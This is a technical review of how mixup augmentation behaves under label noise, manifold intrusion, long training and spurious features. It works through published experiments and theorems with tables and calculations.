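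In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) use Pereira and colleagues' experiments to draw the harsher conclusion that augmentation degrades performance in most cases. This is wrong for mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it raised both the best and the final accuracy in all eight noise settings. Zheng and Teng also derive upper bounds on the error that become looser with augmentation, but a looser bound only means a weaker guarantee, and the error itself may still be lower.

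#### The point at which wrong labels win

How widely the errors spread over the other classes also determines how much noise any method can tolerate. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call the number of wrong classes that each class can turn into the spread, s. Suppose that the noise rate is η and that the errors divide evenly among these s classes. The true class keeps a share 1 − η of the labels and each wrong class gets η/s, so the true class has the most labels as long as

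η < s/(s + 1)

The limit is 90% for symmetric noise with ten classes (s = 9) but only 50% if every error goes to the same class. Mixing cannot change this limit because it does not affect the bias in the labels.

Oyen and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet with mixup on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on correct labels:

| Noise rate | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
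| 40% | 77.8% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 28.2% |

Accuracy collapses somewhere between 40% and 60% wrong labels when s = 1, and between 60% and 80% when s = 2, as the formula predicts. The table has no ERM result for comparison, so it doesn't show how much mixup helps.

They also let the errors depend on the individual image, so that images resembling another class were more likely to be given that class's label. At a noise rate of 40%, accuracy with mixup was between 76.1% and 82.5%, depending on the spread, which is lower than in the corresponding row of the table. Pereira and colleagues call such errors semantic noise. They studied this noise only on Clothing1M, a collection of a million images from shopping sites with naturally occurring label errors, and did not test mixup by itself there.

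#### Human errors

Human mistakes have some structure, though less than the usual asymmetric noise. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examines the labels that people gave to CIFAR images. In CIFAR-100N, annotators mostly confused a class with fewer than four others. However, 25% of the labels fell outside the correct superclass (a group of five related classes, such as aquatic mammals), and another 15% were wrong but within it. Pereira and colleagues' asymmetric noise for CIFAR-100 only swaps labels within a superclass.

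Liu, Li and colleagues tested mixup on five sets of human labels, four for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, as well as on Clothing1M, where they put the share of wrong labels at about 38%. The table leaves out two of the CIFAR-10 sets, Rand2 and Rand3, which gave results close to those for Rand1:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | ERM, best | ERM, final | Mixup, best | Mixup, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
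| CIFAR-10N (Rand1) | 17% | 86.1% | 82.5% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10N (Worst) | 40% | 77.2% | 62.5% | 82.4% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 46.3% | 42.1% | 51.4% | 50.2% |
| Clothing1M | about 38% | 62.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% | 64.2% |

Mixup raised final accuracy by 4.9 to 8.0 points and best accuracy by about 5 points in every case. These gains are closer to those under symmetric noise than to the 1.4-point gain under asymmetric noise. They are probably the most useful figures for someone with an ordinary crowdsourced dataset. On the noisier version of CIFAR-10N, however, the mixup network still lost 14 points of accuracy between its best epoch and its last.

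The introduction to *SelectMix* states that plain mixup lowers accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, but the paper's own experiments contradict this. In them, mixup raised best-epoch accuracy by 1.4 points and final accuracy by 4.6. However, mixup severely reduced final accuracy on two simpler datasets. With 50% symmetric noise, it fell from 99.3% under ERM to 71.2% under mixup on handwritten digits (MNIST), and from 91.5% to 72.3% on small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Best-epoch accuracy hardly differed. Oddly, the wrong labels barely hurt ERM in these experiments, whereas in Pereira and colleagues' experiment on MNIST with the same noise rate, ERM finished at 79.2% and mixup at 79.1%. The size of the loss may therefore be particular to one training setup, but neither experiment suggests that mixup protects final accuracy on MNIST.

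#### Errors chosen by an attacker

An attacker can put wrong labels where smoothness gives no protection. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) train a network on correct labels, record which wrong label would cause the highest loss for each image, and then assign those labels to the images where that loss is greatest. These errors tend to cluster far from the boundaries between classes. Networks learn them before the correct labels, which also undermines early stopping.

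With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed in this way, ordinary training reached at most 58.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% under symmetric noise. DivideMix, which combines mixup with the detection of wrong labels, fell from 95.1% to 58.4%. Plain mixup was not among the eleven methods tested. There is little reason to expect it to help much, because a model can fit a cluster of identical wrong labels without an isolated steep peak.

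### Pretrained models and text

Many classifiers now start from a large pretrained model and train only a small new part on top. Herde and colleagues used this setup for five datasets. The pretrained model was DINOv2 for the three image datasets and BERT for the two text datasets. They froze the pretrained model, so only the new classification layers could memorise the wrong labels.

As a simple baseline, they took the majority vote of the annotators as the label and trained with plain mixup. Over all eleven of their datasets, which also included tables of numbers, this closed much of the gap between training on noisy and on correct labels in almost every case. The effect of mixing within their own method varied more:

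| Dataset | Wrong labels | Final accuracy without mixing | Final accuracy at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe (images) | 26% | 83.7% | 85.8% |
| Flowers102 (images) | 68% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| DTD (images) | 77% | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| AG News (text) | 57% | 77.9% | 86.2% |
| TREC-6 (text) | 37% | 93.3% | 92.3% |

Mixup adds about two points of accuracy on each image collection, compared with nearly ten at the same setting on CIFAR-10N, where the whole network trained from scratch. On the text datasets, it raises accuracy on one and lowers it on the other. Pretrained models tended to do best with smaller values of α than networks trained from scratch, so the large values from 2017 are a poor default for them.

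### What average accuracy leaves out

All these accuracies are averages, so they can hide a large loss in a small group. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images in the Waterbirds training set. If mixup lowered accuracy by 50 points on a group of that size and raised it by one point on every other group, average accuracy would still rise by 0.4 points.

Suppressing memorisation may hurt small groups. Becker and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, and added a penalty that suppresses memorisation directly. The network then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. They suggest that memorising single examples helps where data are scarce, because a new image may resemble one of the few the network has seen. Mixup restrains memorisation less completely than this penalty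 and may not have the same effect, but it treats wrong labels and correct labels on rare examples the same way.

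## When does mixing do harm by creating wrong labels of its own?

Mixup gives the average of two inputs the average of their labels. This new label can be wrong even when every original label is correct. For example, three training examples might lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. The average of the two A examples is an input at 1 with the label A, but the real example at 1 belongs to class B.

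Mixing creates a wrong label when a mixture coincides with a valid input whose true label differs from the mixed label. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) call this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. The data manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as all pictures of a readable digit. For example, a handwritten "1" on top of a "5" can look like an "8", but its mixed label is half "1" and half "5". No classifier can give both answers for the same picture, so it has to fit either the real digit or the mixture badly.

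*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that mixtures can also contradict each other. In the example with three points, an equal blend of 0 and 1 lies at 0.5 and is labelled half A, half B. A blend of 75% of the example at 0 and 25% of the example at 2 also lies at 0.5, but is labelled entirely A. The paper proposes favouring pairs that are close together. Mixing only neighbours here would remove both contradictions.

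Intrusion is harder to notice in text because mixup for text usually averages embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model, and nobody can read the result. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, used a large language model to turn mixed embeddings back into sentences. They found that intrusion was common, with some of the sentences belonging to a class that neither original sentence had. However, the language model can make mistakes when it reconstructs a sentence, so mixing may not have caused all of these cases.

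### A dataset that mixup fails to fit

Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the three points from the example. The table gives the probability of class A that the network predicted at each point:

| Mixing strength | At 0 (class A) | At 1 (class B) | At 2 (class A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| α = 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| α = 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

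With strong mixing, the network misclassified the example at 1. If λ is always one half, three of the nine ordered pairs give an input at 1. Two combine 0 with 2 and have the label A, and the third combines 1 with itself and has the label B. The best prediction at 1 then gives A a probability of two-thirds, close to the 0.650 in the last row. At α = 1, the mixtures of 0 and 2 spread over the whole interval and few land near 1, so the network still predicts the real label, B, at that point.

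This result is compatible with the theorem that a sufficiently flexible classifier with the lowest mixup loss fits every training label, because such a classifier can predict B at exactly 1 and A immediately beside it. A neural network computes a continuous function, so its output at 1 has to resemble its output nearby, where A dominates. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that however narrow this neighbourhood is, a large enough α causes an error. They also construct similar datasets on which mixup fails at α = 1.

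The conflict can't arise if no training example lies on a line between two others, at least one of them from a different class. To see whether image datasets come close to violating this condition, Chidambaram and colleagues blended pairs of images in nearly equal proportions, using a fifth of each dataset. They then measured the distance from each blend to images of classes other than those of the two blended images. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. Deep networks can change their output over much shorter distances, so they can fit both the blends and the real images. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore dispute Guo and colleagues' suggestion that intrusion explains why large values of α reduce accuracy on these datasets.

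The measurement suggests that exact collisions are unlikely, but it does not show how mixing affects predictions on new images. Networks generalise by giving similar outputs for similar pictures, even when many of the pixels differ. A network's output for the blend of "1" and "5" could therefore be somewhat like its output for a real "8", although the two images are far apart pixel by pixel.

### How often are mixed labels wrong?

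Liu and colleagues, who calculated the minimum of the mixup loss, also derived a lower bound on the probability of a wrong mixed label. Let fⱼ(x) be the true probability that an input x belongs to class j, and let x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′ be a mixture. Draw one label at random from the true probabilities at x̃ and another from the mixed label. The probability that they differ is at least

½ · max over j of |fⱼ(x̃) − [λfⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x′)]|

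For the equal blend of 0 and 2, the true probability of A is 0 and the mixed label gives it 1, so the bound is 50%. The label there is always wrong, so the bound can be far below the true error rate. Liu and colleagues state the bound for the most probable class under each distribution rather than for labels drawn at random, but that version can fail. If the true probabilities are 60% and 40% and the mixed ones are 70% and 30%, the most probable class is the same under both, so the labels never differ, yet the formula gives a lower bound of 5%.

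If every fⱼ changes linearly between the two inputs, the bound is zero and the mixed label is exactly right. Otherwise, mixing introduces errors for at least some values of λ. It always introduces an error when the mixture truly belongs to a class that neither original belongs to. If both originals share a class and the mixture also belongs to it, there is no error.

The same problem arises when a model predicts a number. Suppose the correct output for an input x is x². Blending the inputs 0 and 2 equally gives the input 1 with a target of 2, the average of 0 and 4, but the correct output is 1. When inputs x and x′ are blended with weights λ and 1 − λ, the error in the target is λ(1 − λ)(x − x′)², so it is largest for equal blends of distant inputs.

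How much label noise mixup adds to photographs depends on whether a blend of two photographs has a true label. Guo and colleagues leave labels undefined outside the data manifold, so in their view mixup cannot mislabel a blend of a cat and a dog that resembles no real picture. Liu and colleagues assume that every blend has true class probabilities. Nobody can measure those probabilities directly, so the practical question is whether accuracy suffers during training.

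### What happens when training continues for too long?

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, using the dataset's ordinary labels and no other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy started to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, which did not happen with ERM. Mixup was still more accurate than ERM for about the first 400 epochs. The original mixup experiments lasted 200 epochs, so they ended at roughly the point where this decline begins.

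Mixup also lost accuracy late in training with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and with VGG16, another image network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy also fell on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but that decline may have another cause, because ERM lost accuracy there too when trained on the full training set. On CIFAR-10, the mixup network's accuracy fell on ordinary test images but kept improving on test images with heavy random pixel noise.

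#### The clean pattern first, the noise later

To explain the decline, Liu and colleagues use their regression model with fixed random features. Its full solution describes each independent direction k of the parameters separately:

θₖ(t) − θₖ* = uₖ(θₖ(0) − θₖ*) + (1 − uₖ)zₖ, where uₖ = e^(−μₖt)

Here θₖ* is the correct value, t is the number of training steps times the learning rate, and μₖ measures how strongly the features vary in that direction. The term zₖ is the error that wrong mixed labels cause in a fully trained model. As uₖ falls from 1 to 0, this error replaces the initial distance from the correct value.

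We can calculate the best stopping time for a single parameter that starts at zero, if the noise has mean zero and variance s². The expected squared error is lowest at

t = (1/μ) · ln(1 + θ*²/s²)

With θ* = 1 and s² = 0.25, the best time to stop training is 1.61/μ. If the variance doubles, the best time is about a third earlier, at 1.10/μ. Without noise, further training never does harm.

Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in an artificial regression task with 20 training examples. Test loss under mixup first fell and then rose. The rise came earlier when every mixture was an equal blend, which was the setting with the most noise. ERM's test loss levelled off, but at a higher value than mixup's.

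The theory is weaker for real mixing errors, because they need not average to zero. In the x² example, they are never negative. For such errors, Liu and colleagues prove only that an upper bound on the model's error falls and then rises, so the error itself may not rise. The evidence that long training does harm therefore comes from the experiments. The gradients of the mixup loss also grew late in training, as they do when networks memorise random labels, which is indirect evidence that noise causes the harm.

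#### Switching back to ordinary training

If the damage comes late, one remedy is to start with mixup and then switch to ERM. A well-timed switch prevented the decline on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and if the switch came too late, the network kept the noise it had already memorised.

These experiments had no deliberately corrupted labels. On a dataset with many wrong labels, turning mixup off could bring back the memorisation that mixup limits. Stopping early with mixup still on seems safer, though the experiments did not compare the two.

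### Does augmentation amplify label noise in general?

Zheng and Teng attempt a general theory of when augmentation helps or harms under label noise. They measure the average difference between the outputs of the best classifier for the noisy data and the best one for clean data, then measure it again after augmenting both datasets. Augmentation helps if it reduces this difference and harms if it increases it.

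Nobody knows the best classifiers for clean data in practice, so Zheng and Teng look for conditions that avoid them. Their main condition uses any classifier h with outputs between 0 and v. Let D be its average difference from the best classifier for the noisy data, and D′ the corresponding figure with augmentation. Augmentation helps if

D − D′ ≥ (average of h on original inputs) + (average of h on augmented inputs) + 2v

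and harms if D′ − D reaches the same threshold. But two outputs between 0 and v differ by at most v, so neither D − D′ nor D′ − D can exceed v, while the threshold is at least 2v. Zheng and Teng describe the condition as loose, but in fact no classifier can ever meet it.

Another condition covers only harm, and one way to satisfy it is for augmentation to move inputs far enough on average compared with their margin, which is how far an input can move before the classifier gets it wrong. The proof uses Markov's inequality to limit the share of inputs moved beyond the margin to at most the average movement divided by the margin, then treats this upper limit as the actual share. Suppose that augmentation moves 1% of images by 100 times the margin and leaves the others alone. The average movement equals the margin, so the upper limit is 100%, but only 1% of images move beyond the margin.

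#### What a looser bound means

Zheng and Teng call augmentation an uncertainty amplifier because it adds terms to their upper bounds. In their analysis of gradient descent, the extra term grows with how far augmentation moves the inputs. For methods that also change labels, such as mixup, the term depends on how much the augmented data differ from the original data.

But a method with a looser error bound does not necessarily have a higher error. In the 2017 experiment with 20% random labels, upper bounds of 20% for ERM and 40% for mixup would both have been correct, even though mixup's test error was much lower.

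The bound for gradient descent also concerns the loss on augmented data. This loss is a poor guide to test error because, under mixup, it stays well above zero even if the network predicts every mixture perfectly. The analysis assumes that the augmented version of one example is independent of all other training examples, which is false whenever mixup blends two different examples.

#### Noisy labels and new domains

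Zheng and Teng derive an upper bound on the error in new domains. The bound is a sum that includes the effects of label noise in the training and test domains and the distances between those domains. They advise against augmentation when the labels are noisy, but they do not show that augmentation increases this sum.

Their further argument starts from the sound result that augmentation cannot make the training domains easier to tell apart if it changes only the inputs, and does so in the same way in every domain. They then apply Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess the source of some data when the possible sources are similar, and conclude that a classifier must be far from the best one in most domains.

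That does not follow. Suppose 100 hospitals produce scans so similar that nobody can tell which hospital a scan came from, and nearly the same classifier is best for all of them. One classifier would then work well everywhere, but the formula wrongly implies that it would be far from the best in about 85% of the hospitals.

#### Evidence of actual harm

Zheng and Teng did no experiments and rely on those of Pereira and colleagues, which show that the effect of augmentation depends heavily on its type. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, random cropping raised the best test accuracy from 41.5% to 58.7%. Applying all the basic transformations together, including rotation, shearing and colour inversion, reduced it to 10.5%, about the same as random guessing.

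Augmentation can also interfere with other defences against wrong labels. Some methods train a network briefly, then treat examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled. In *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation during this first phase can have a harmful effect on how the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples develop. But with a suitable augmentation strategy, they improved a leading method at every noise level they tested.

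### Signs of trouble

A small training set is one reason for caution. Guo and colleagues compared ERM with mixup at its default strength on full and reduced versions of CIFAR:

| Training set | Test error, ERM | Test error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, one fifth | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100, full | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100, one fifth | 28.5% | 29.4% |

Mixup helped on both full datasets and did slightly worse than ERM on both reduced ones. The difference on the reduced CIFAR-10 is only 20 of 10,000 test images, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so this is weak evidence that mixup does harm and better evidence that its benefit can disappear. Mixup also raised the error from 53.0% to 54.9% on a low-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.3 million training images, so dataset size was not the only factor.

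Liu and colleagues found that accuracy under mixup starts to decline earlier when there are fewer training examples. Random cropping and flipping delayed the decline considerably, but it still appeared in runs of up to 7,000 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10. The training loss continues to fall while test accuracy gets worse, so anyone training for a long time with mixup needs a separate validation set to decide when to stop.

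Even in a large dataset, mixing can create wrong labels when one class lies between two others. If a medical classifier grades a disease as mild, moderate or severe, a blend of a mild and a severe scan might look moderate, but mixup would label it partly mild and partly severe.

The risk is greatest when the class in the middle is rare. In the three-point example, class B is at 1, and class A is now split equally between 0 and 2. If B makes up a share b of the data and every mixture is an equal blend, a mixture falls at 1 with the label A with probability (1 − b)²/2, and with the label B with probability b². The correct label, B, has a majority at 1 only if b is above about 41%. If b is 5%, more than 99% of the inputs at 1 have the wrong label.

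When the labels are reliable, a simple check is to compare how well ERM and mixup fit the original training examples of each class. If mixup fits a class that lies between others much worse than ERM does, intrusion is a likely cause. The problem may not show up in average training accuracy when that class is small.

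## Does plain mixup lower worst-group error when the labels are clean?

Mixup does not reliably lower worst-group error when the labels are clean. It has lowered the error on some datasets and raised it on others, and its average effect in the largest benchmark was close to zero. Theory predicts harm in some cases, because mixup can lead a linear classifier to rely entirely on a spurious feature that hardly varies within each class.

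Yao and colleagues compared ERM with mixing of randomly paired examples. They call the second method "vanilla mixup" throughout, but on most datasets they used a relative of mixup. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label according to area. Manifold Mixup averages the representations inside the network instead of the inputs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs:

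| Dataset | Mixing method | ERM | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixup | 63.7% | 56.2% |
| ColoredMNIST | Mixup | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| CelebA | CutMix | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| CivilComments | Manifold Mixup | 56.0% | 67.2% |
| FMoW | CutMix | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| MetaShift | CutMix | 52.1% | 51.3% |

The last two datasets involve domain shift. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from after 2015. In this version of MetaShift, the classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in some settings and is tested on pictures of cats or dogs with shelves.

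Only the Waterbirds row is a test of plain mixup on clean labels, because a quarter of the ColoredMNIST labels are flipped. The differences on CelebA and MetaShift are small compared with the variation between runs. The two large effects are a loss of 7.5 points on Waterbirds and a gain of 11.2 points on CivilComments.

Mixup seems to have made the classifier worse in general on Waterbirds, rather than more reliant on the background. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 81.0%. If these averages weight each group by its share of the training images, as Sagawa and colleagues' do, the two rare groups carry only 5% of the weight, so accuracy on the two common groups must have fallen from at least 96.8% to at most 82.3%. The background gives the right answer in those groups, so a classifier that relied on it more heavily would have done better there.

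On CivilComments, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points while worst-group accuracy rose. This may be because the classifier labelled more comments as toxic, which would raise accuracy on toxic comments, the minority, and lower it on the rest.

Yao and colleagues also measured how much a classifier's outputs reveal about the spurious feature by training a second, simple model to predict the colour or background from them. On ColoredMNIST, this model's accuracy was 82.9% for ERM and 92.3% for mixup, so mixup made the colour easier to recover. On Waterbirds, it was 95.0% for ERM and 94.5% for mixup. This measure is imperfect because even an ideal bird classifier's outputs would help predict the background when birds and backgrounds usually match. Still, neither result suggests that mixup removes spurious information.

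### A benchmark of twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data, and repeated the training three times. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on nine of the datasets for models trained and selected without group labels. Without those labels, they selected the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class.

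| Dataset | Content | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| MultiNLI | Pairs of sentences | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| ImageNetBG | Objects on new backgrounds | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| NICO++ | Objects in six contexts | 35.0% | 30.0% |
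| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 41.7% | 37.4% |

The mean over all 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM and 60.0% for mixup. Some of the differences on individual datasets are also weaker evidence than they seem. On NICO++, each combination of object and context has 50 test pictures, so a gap of five points corresponds to two or three pictures per run.

Yang and colleagues also selected models in two other ways. When validation examples had group labels, they selected by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The means were then 60.5% for ERM and 60.2% for mixup, and the CivilComments results were 63.2% for ERM and 66.1% for mixup. To find the best result each method could achieve, they also selected models on the test set itself, and both means were 62.0%.

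The three datasets missing from the table are MIMICNotes (hospital notes), CXRMultisite (X-rays from two sources) and Living17 (animals). Their figures in the paper's summary do not match its detailed results. For Living17, for example, the summary gives average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. Using the detailed worst-group figures, the two methods remain nearly equal, with means of 50.8% for ERM and 51.2% for mixup under selection on the test set.

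#### Why do the two studies disagree about Waterbirds?

Mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.5 points in Yao and colleagues' study and raised it by 8.4 points in Yang and colleagues' study. Both used a pretrained ResNet-50, but Yao and colleagues trained it for up to 300 epochs with minibatches of 16, or about 90,000 updates on 4,795 images, while Yang and colleagues made 5,000 updates with larger minibatches. Liu and colleagues saw accuracy decline under mixup during long training on a small dataset, so overtraining may explain the drop Yao and colleagues found, though neither Waterbirds study tested this.

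Yang and colleagues' search may also have missed the best settings for mixup. Their default α was 0.2, but they drew random values between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. About half of those draws therefore exceeded 100, far above the values of 0.1 to 0.4 that helped Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet.

Model selection and pretraining mattered more than mixup. Averaged over methods and datasets, selecting models by overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below the best possible selection, while selecting by worst-class accuracy left it only 2.4 points below. The choice of pretraining data had an even larger effect on Waterbirds. With one type of network, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 49.4% after pretraining on ImageNet and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures.

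Methods that target imbalance directly also did better than mixup, even without group labels. Resampling the classes gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 64.3%. Training with ERM and then retraining only the last layer on balanced classes gave 66.1%.

### Why might mixup favour a spurious feature?

*For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves that mixup can make a linear classifier ignore the object in a picture and use only the background. A two-feature example shows why.

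Let the two classes be y = +1 and y = −1, equally common. The background feature is always 0.1y, so it is constant within each class. The object feature is y or 3y with equal probability, perhaps because some birds are more clearly visible than others. A linear classifier computes the score

s = w_b · + w_o · (object)

and predicts the class from the sign of s. The object separates the classes by a much wider margin, since it is never closer to zero than 1, while the background is always at a distance of 0.1.

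With ERM and no penalty on the weights, gradient descent gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, the classifier with the smallest weights for which y · s is at least 1 on every training example. Here it has w_b ≈ 0.10 and w_o ≈ 0.99. If a bird later appears on the other class's background, y · s is still at least 0.98, so the classifier gets it right.

Under mixup, all mixtures with the same two labels and the same λ have the same target. If the classifier uses the object, their scores differ, because each object feature can have two sizes. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is higher when the scores vary than when they all equal their mean. Adding 20w_o to w_b and then setting w_o to zero removes the variation without changing the mean, since the object feature averages 2y and 20 × 0.1 = 2. This lowers the loss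 of any classifier that uses the object, so the best classifier under mixup ignores it.

At α = 1, the model's background weight is about 35, and it gives the correct class a probability of about 97% on every training example. When a bird appears on the other class's background, the model gives the wrong class that same probability, so worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Under mixup, a mixture with a 70% target has one ideal score, and any deviation from it raises the loss. Under ERM, a higher score for the correct class always lowers the loss, so many classifiers can approach a loss of zero, and the choice between them depends on the size of their weights. To reach the same mean score, the background needs a weight 20 times that of the object, which makes the squared penalty 400 times as large, so weight decay favours the object.

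#### The theorem

Chidambaram and Ge divide the coordinates of the input x into a low-variance set L, such as the background, and a high-variance set H, such as the object. They assume that the inputs average to zero, that the L coordinates have some average relation to the class, and that y · x varies in every direction within H. Write Σ_L for the covariance matrix of y · x in the L coordinates. Every weight vector w that minimises the mixup loss then satisfies

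‖w_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

where w_H is the part of w that acts on H. As the low-variance feature becomes constant within each class, the weight on the other feature shrinks to zero. This holds for every symmetric distribution of λ except one that only produces 0 and 1, so no choice of α avoids it. They prove the same result for label smoothing, which also asks for a particular score.

Their result for ERM needs another assumption, that for every direction in L some direction in H separates all the examples by more. With any positive amount of weight decay, at least half of the squared length of w then lies in H:

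‖w_H‖² ≥ ½‖w‖²

The same bound holds for the max-margin solution.

### Tests with images

Chidambaram and Ge tested the prediction using the 10,000 training pictures of aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. After rescaling each colour channel to mean 0 and variance 1, they replaced the red value of each picture's top-left pixel with −0.1 for an aeroplane and 0.1 for a car. They left this pixel unchanged in the 2,000 test pictures.

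They then trained logistic regression models for 100 epochs, with 20 values of α between 0 and 8 or 20 strengths of weight decay between 0 and 0.1. They ran each setting five times. Test error was high for every value of α and much lower with any weight decay above zero. The trained weights confirmed that the mixup models relied on the altered number. A smaller test with 1,000 training pictures of apples and aquarium fish from CIFAR-100 had the same outcome.

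The failure is severe because the altered number returns to its normal range in the test pictures, where its standard deviation is about 1. A weight large enough to make ±0.1 useful in training therefore adds random variation at test time that is about ten times as large as the ±0.1 signal.

The second test used a more realistic spurious feature. Chidambaram and Ge gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own background colour, so dark that people can hardly tell the colours apart, and reassigned the colours among the digits in the test set. They trained a two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units for 20 epochs. Every mixup setting again had a high test error, and weight decay again did much better.

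These experiments do not show that adding mixup to ordinary training does harm. Chidambaram and Ge report high error for every value of α they tried, including 0, so ERM without weight decay apparently failed too, perhaps because training stopped long before the classifier came near the max-margin solution. The results are better evidence that weight decay helps and that mixup is no substitute for it.

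### What do the assumptions exclude?

The theorem covers mixup without weight decay, but most people use the two together. In the example with two features, the mixup solution needs a background weight of about 35, which even mild weight decay would penalise heavily. Chidambaram and Ge varied the two separately, so their experiments do not show how much protection weight decay gives when mixup is also on.

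The bound is also informative only if the spurious feature is nearly constant within each class. Real backgrounds vary, and some don't match the class. Suppose the example's background matches the class in 95% of training pictures, as in Waterbirds, and is otherwise independent of the object. We can solve this case exactly for squared loss, where mixup and ERM give the same linear classifier. If we multiply each feature by the label y, the feature's weight is proportional to the mean of the product divided by its variance. The background therefore gets more than 23 times the object's weight.

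The background then contributes 4.7 to the score, for or against the correct class, and the object contributes 2 or 6 in favour of it. When the background is misleading, the classifier gets the clearly visible birds right (6 − 4.7 > 0) and the others wrong (2 − 4.7 < 0). Worst-group accuracy is 50%, but it would be 0% without the few training examples whose background doesn't match the class. The calculation also shows that ERM with squared loss, like mixup, favours low-variance features.

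For neural networks, Chidambaram and Ge prove only a lower bound on the loss:

mixup loss ≥ minimum loss + C · V

Here C is a positive constant and V is the average variance of the network's outputs among mixtures with the same labels and the same λ. A network needs consistent outputs to get a low mixup loss. It could achieve this by using the background, but a network that recognised every bird perfectly would be just as consistent, so the bound does not determine which feature a deep network learns. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that the bound leaves out the course of training and that their experiments are small.

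### Can mixup help with rare features?

Two theoretical papers from 2023 are more favourable to mixup. Zou and colleagues prove that mixup can learn both a common and a rare feature of a class in a setting where ERM fails to learn both. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* proves a similar result for classes that have several identifying features. Chidambaram and Ge argue that both results are compatible with their theorem, because in all three cases mixup favours whatever makes the outputs vary least.

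In Zou and colleagues' model, the common and rare features are both constant within a class, while the accompanying noise varies widely. The low-variance features are therefore the genuine ones, and preferring them helps. In Chidambaram and Ge's examples, however, the low-variance feature is misleading.

Learning several features can also reduce variance. Suppose that wheels and headlights independently indicate a car, each with a mean strength of 1 and a variance of 1. Averaging the two keeps the mean at 1 and halves the variance, so mixup favours using both. ERM without a penalty on the weights puts less pressure on the model to learn the second feature once the first is enough to fit the training labels.

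Another difference is that the two 2023 papers analyse how two-layer networks learn during training, while Chidambaram and Ge study the best linear classifier. The 2023 papers also fix λ at a single value and use ERM without weight decay as the baseline, so they do not show that mixup would still have an advantage over ERM with weight decay.

Mixup's effect on worst-group error depends largely on why a group is difficult. If a small group looks distinctive, such as a rare breed of dog, the results on rare features give some reason to expect mixup to help. But waterbirds on land have the same feathers and beaks as other waterbirds. They are difficult because their background is associated with the wrong class, so a method that learns rare features has no additional features to learn from them.

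### Gains in one class, losses in another

An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects on different classes. Yang and colleagues report average accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the classes. With two classes, we can work out both class accuracies from these figures if we know how common each class is. The estimates below assume that the classes are as common in the test data as in training, and they use the models selected on the test set:

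| Dataset | Class | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| MIMICNotes | Patient survived | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| MIMICNotes | Patient died | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| CelebA | Dark hair | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 91.0% | 89.8% |

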